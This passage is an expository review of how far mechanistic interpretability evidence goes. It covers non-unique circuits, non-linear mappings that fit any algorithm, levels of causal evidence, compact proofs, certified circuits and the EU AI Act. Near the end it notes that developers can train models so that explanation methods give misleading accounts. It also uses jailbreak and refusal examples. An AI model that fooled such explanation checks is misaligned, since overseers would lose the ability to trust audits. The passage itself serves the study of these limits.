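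These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The search did not require a circuit to be as small as possible, so two of the 85 circuits may differ by a single unnecessary connection. The networks are also tiny, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that size alone doesn't remove the problem.

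Later work found alternatives in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits with different structures that do the same job in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Which of these circuits a search finds depends on the inputs. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested all subsets of small groups of neurons and found more alternatives for uncertain answers than for confident ones.

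Whether this matters depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control without being the only one. A circuit that reproduces the network's answers still does so even if other circuits do too. But validation also involves negative claims, such as "the network doesn't use wheels to recognise oxen". A circuit without a wheel component can't establish this, because the network may contain another circuit that has one.

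### When the mapping does the work

The usual test for whether a network implements a particular algorithm extends activation patching. For example, an algorithm for naming who received the drink might keep a variable for the order in which the names appear. The examiner decides which part of the model's activations represents this variable, replaces that part with its value from another sentence, and checks whether the model now gives the name that the algorithm would give. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two names match.

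The part that represents the variable is rarely a single neuron, so a program learns a mapping from activations to variables. Researchers normally restrict it to linear mappings, which amount to choosing directions in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, given four further assumptions:

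- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- Each layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Some activation in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The guarantee depends mostly on the second assumption. If a layer still contains all the information in the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input and compute the variable itself. The mapping can then score perfectly even if the network never computes the variable.

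In experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a small invertible neural network as the mapping. On the naming task, it scored 100% for Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear mappings, the score for the largest model they tested was nearly perfect only after full training, so the linear test could still distinguish a trained model from a random one.

The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that a program can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. On another task, one candidate algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of mapping tested. Restricting the test to linear mappings avoids the problem but requires assuming that networks store information linearly. SAE features and steering directions rely on the same assumption, and there is evidence that some concepts do not fit it.

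### What each kind of evidence supports

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) respond to problems like these with ideas from causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data. They sort evidence into three levels and explain which claims each level can support, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | Question | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
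|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do these activations predict refusal? | An examiner can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, which change would have caused a refusal? | That change would have worked on this prompt | The change would work on other prompts |

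A label that predicts when a feature activates is correlational evidence, however well it scores. Ablation and steering provide causal evidence. Neither justifies calling a set of components "the circuit" for a behaviour, because other components might also be able to produce it.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. They judged this mostly from verbs such as "encodes", so the result depends on how one reads them. They attribute the overreading to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not treat it as a sign that the papers' findings are unreliable.

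They also regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because an examiner can run the same prompt through the same model with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. The hard part is deciding what else to hold fixed. When an examiner ablates an attention head, the outputs of later heads may change, and the result depends on whether the examiner allows those changes. The claim "Head A was necessary for this answer" is therefore incomplete until the examiner specifies whether they were allowed.

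An intervention can also change more than the concept it is named for, because a direction may mix two concepts that always occur together in the data. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of SAE that is trained on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, change together in every pair, the features will not represent them separately. The guarantee therefore depends on how varied the pairs are, which an examiner can check before relying on the features.

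Even a feature that looks well established can fail on different data. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found a refusal feature using chat-formatted text, but it failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text.

### Proofs built from mechanisms

The strongest form of evidence is a mathematical proof about the network's behaviour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how an account of a network's mechanism can shorten such a proof. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models average 99.92% accuracy.

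The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ = 16.8 million possible inputs. This requires no understanding of how the model works, but the computation grows so fast with input length that it soon becomes impossible. The researchers therefore worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest number usually gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and a proof can check the weighting and the copying separately.

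No such account is exact, so the proof has to assume worst-case values for whatever the mechanism leaves out. The table gives the average accuracy that different proofs guarantee.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the model's main paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the paths | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

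The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. The shorter proofs lose much more, although the models haven't changed. Part of the loss comes from small leftover effects with no clear structure. In practice these mostly cancel out, but the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. With a cruder limit on the leftovers, the last proof in the table guarantees an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the approach on larger models, because the worst case grows with every component the leftovers pass through.

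The method can also test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a more faithful explanation leads to a higher guaranteed accuracy, and a simpler one to a shorter proof. The test doesn't need a language model to judge the wording, but the examiner does need an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "a picture of an ox".

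### Certified circuits and their size

Without such a definition, an examiner can still prove that a circuit behaves like the whole network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs, then has to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount δ:

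|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every input z close to the chosen examples

The search starts with the full network and removes components one by one, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the statement. An ordinary search does the same but checks only the example inputs. The certified circuits always satisfied the condition for all nearby inputs, and the table shows how often the ordinary circuits also did.

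| Task | Components | Ordinary circuits that passed | Time, ordinary | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters for the photographs, compared with 16 for ordinary circuits. Agreement on a few test pictures is poor evidence that a circuit behaves like the network, even on almost identical pictures. But the guarantee covers only small changes to the pixels, so it would not cover a change as large as pasting a source tag into a picture of a horse. ResNet-50 also has more than 300 times as many filters as the largest network in the table.

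Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against different reference values for the removed components, rather than a single value such as zero. Their verifier checks every combination of values that the removed components can take across a range of inputs. This test was passed by 46% of the photograph circuits found with zero as the reference value.

A certified circuit need not be the only one. In a toy example from the same paper, six components combine by XOR, written ⊕, to give the second of two inputs, x₂:

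- v1 = x₂
- v2 = v3 = x₁
- v4 = v5 = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v6 = 0

The component v1 computes the output by itself, and so do v2 and v4 together, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Both circuits are correct on every input, and they share no components. The example also shows a weakness of testing components one at a time. The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 fails if any one of them is removed, so each seems necessary, but v1 still works if v2 and v3 are both removed.

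By late 2026, researchers had extended proofs of this kind to small transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies what attention heads do in a neighbourhood of an input, in synthetic transformers with up to four layers. It also demonstrates, in a model with 1,218 parameters, that certificates can guide the removal of attention heads.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit that closes quotation marks. A solver confirmed that the circuit gives the required output on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, that each of its three connections is necessary, and that small changes to the final activations do not alter the answer. However, the proof applies to a rebuilt version of the circuit, not to the unmodified model. Somani first tried to verify circuits as a search had found them and concluded that, at scale, one has to build what one wants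 to verify.

Some proofs use internal components without explaining them. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) look for a formula that guarantees a certain class for every input that satisfies it, including untested inputs. To make the search manageable, they fix some neurons as active or inactive, matching their states on an example input. This allowed them to handle deeper networks than earlier logical methods could. The formulas remain large and complex, and they describe regions of inputs without identifying what any neuron represents.

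Anani and colleagues' stability guarantee applies to larger networks, ResNet-101 and GPT-2 Small, because it treats the circuit-finding method as a black box and doesn't require proving anything about the network's calculations. For the same reason, it can't rule out any behaviour of the network.

### Legal requirements

An explanation that a company submits to a regulator needs to hold up when checked by people who might have done the analysis differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuit-level evidence changes when the original analysis choices are replaced with equally defensible ones. It also cites work showing that two common scores for explanations can rise without any change in the predictions or the explanations. A developer can also train a model so that standard explanation methods produce misleading explanations of it.

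The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, does not require evidence about individual neurons, features or circuits. For high-risk systems, it requires technical documentation of the system's general logic, main design choices, and testing procedures and results. The documentation must also describe how the software components fit together, but these are parts of the software system, not parts of the trained network. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

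The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation covers the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, so a provider could comply without identifying any neurons. A provider may include component-level findings in the documentation as supporting evidence, but the Act sets no standard for judging them.

An outside body assessing a high-risk system can request access to the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and all other reasonable ways of checking conformity have proved insufficient. Even then, the Act does not require the assessor to explain the model's components.
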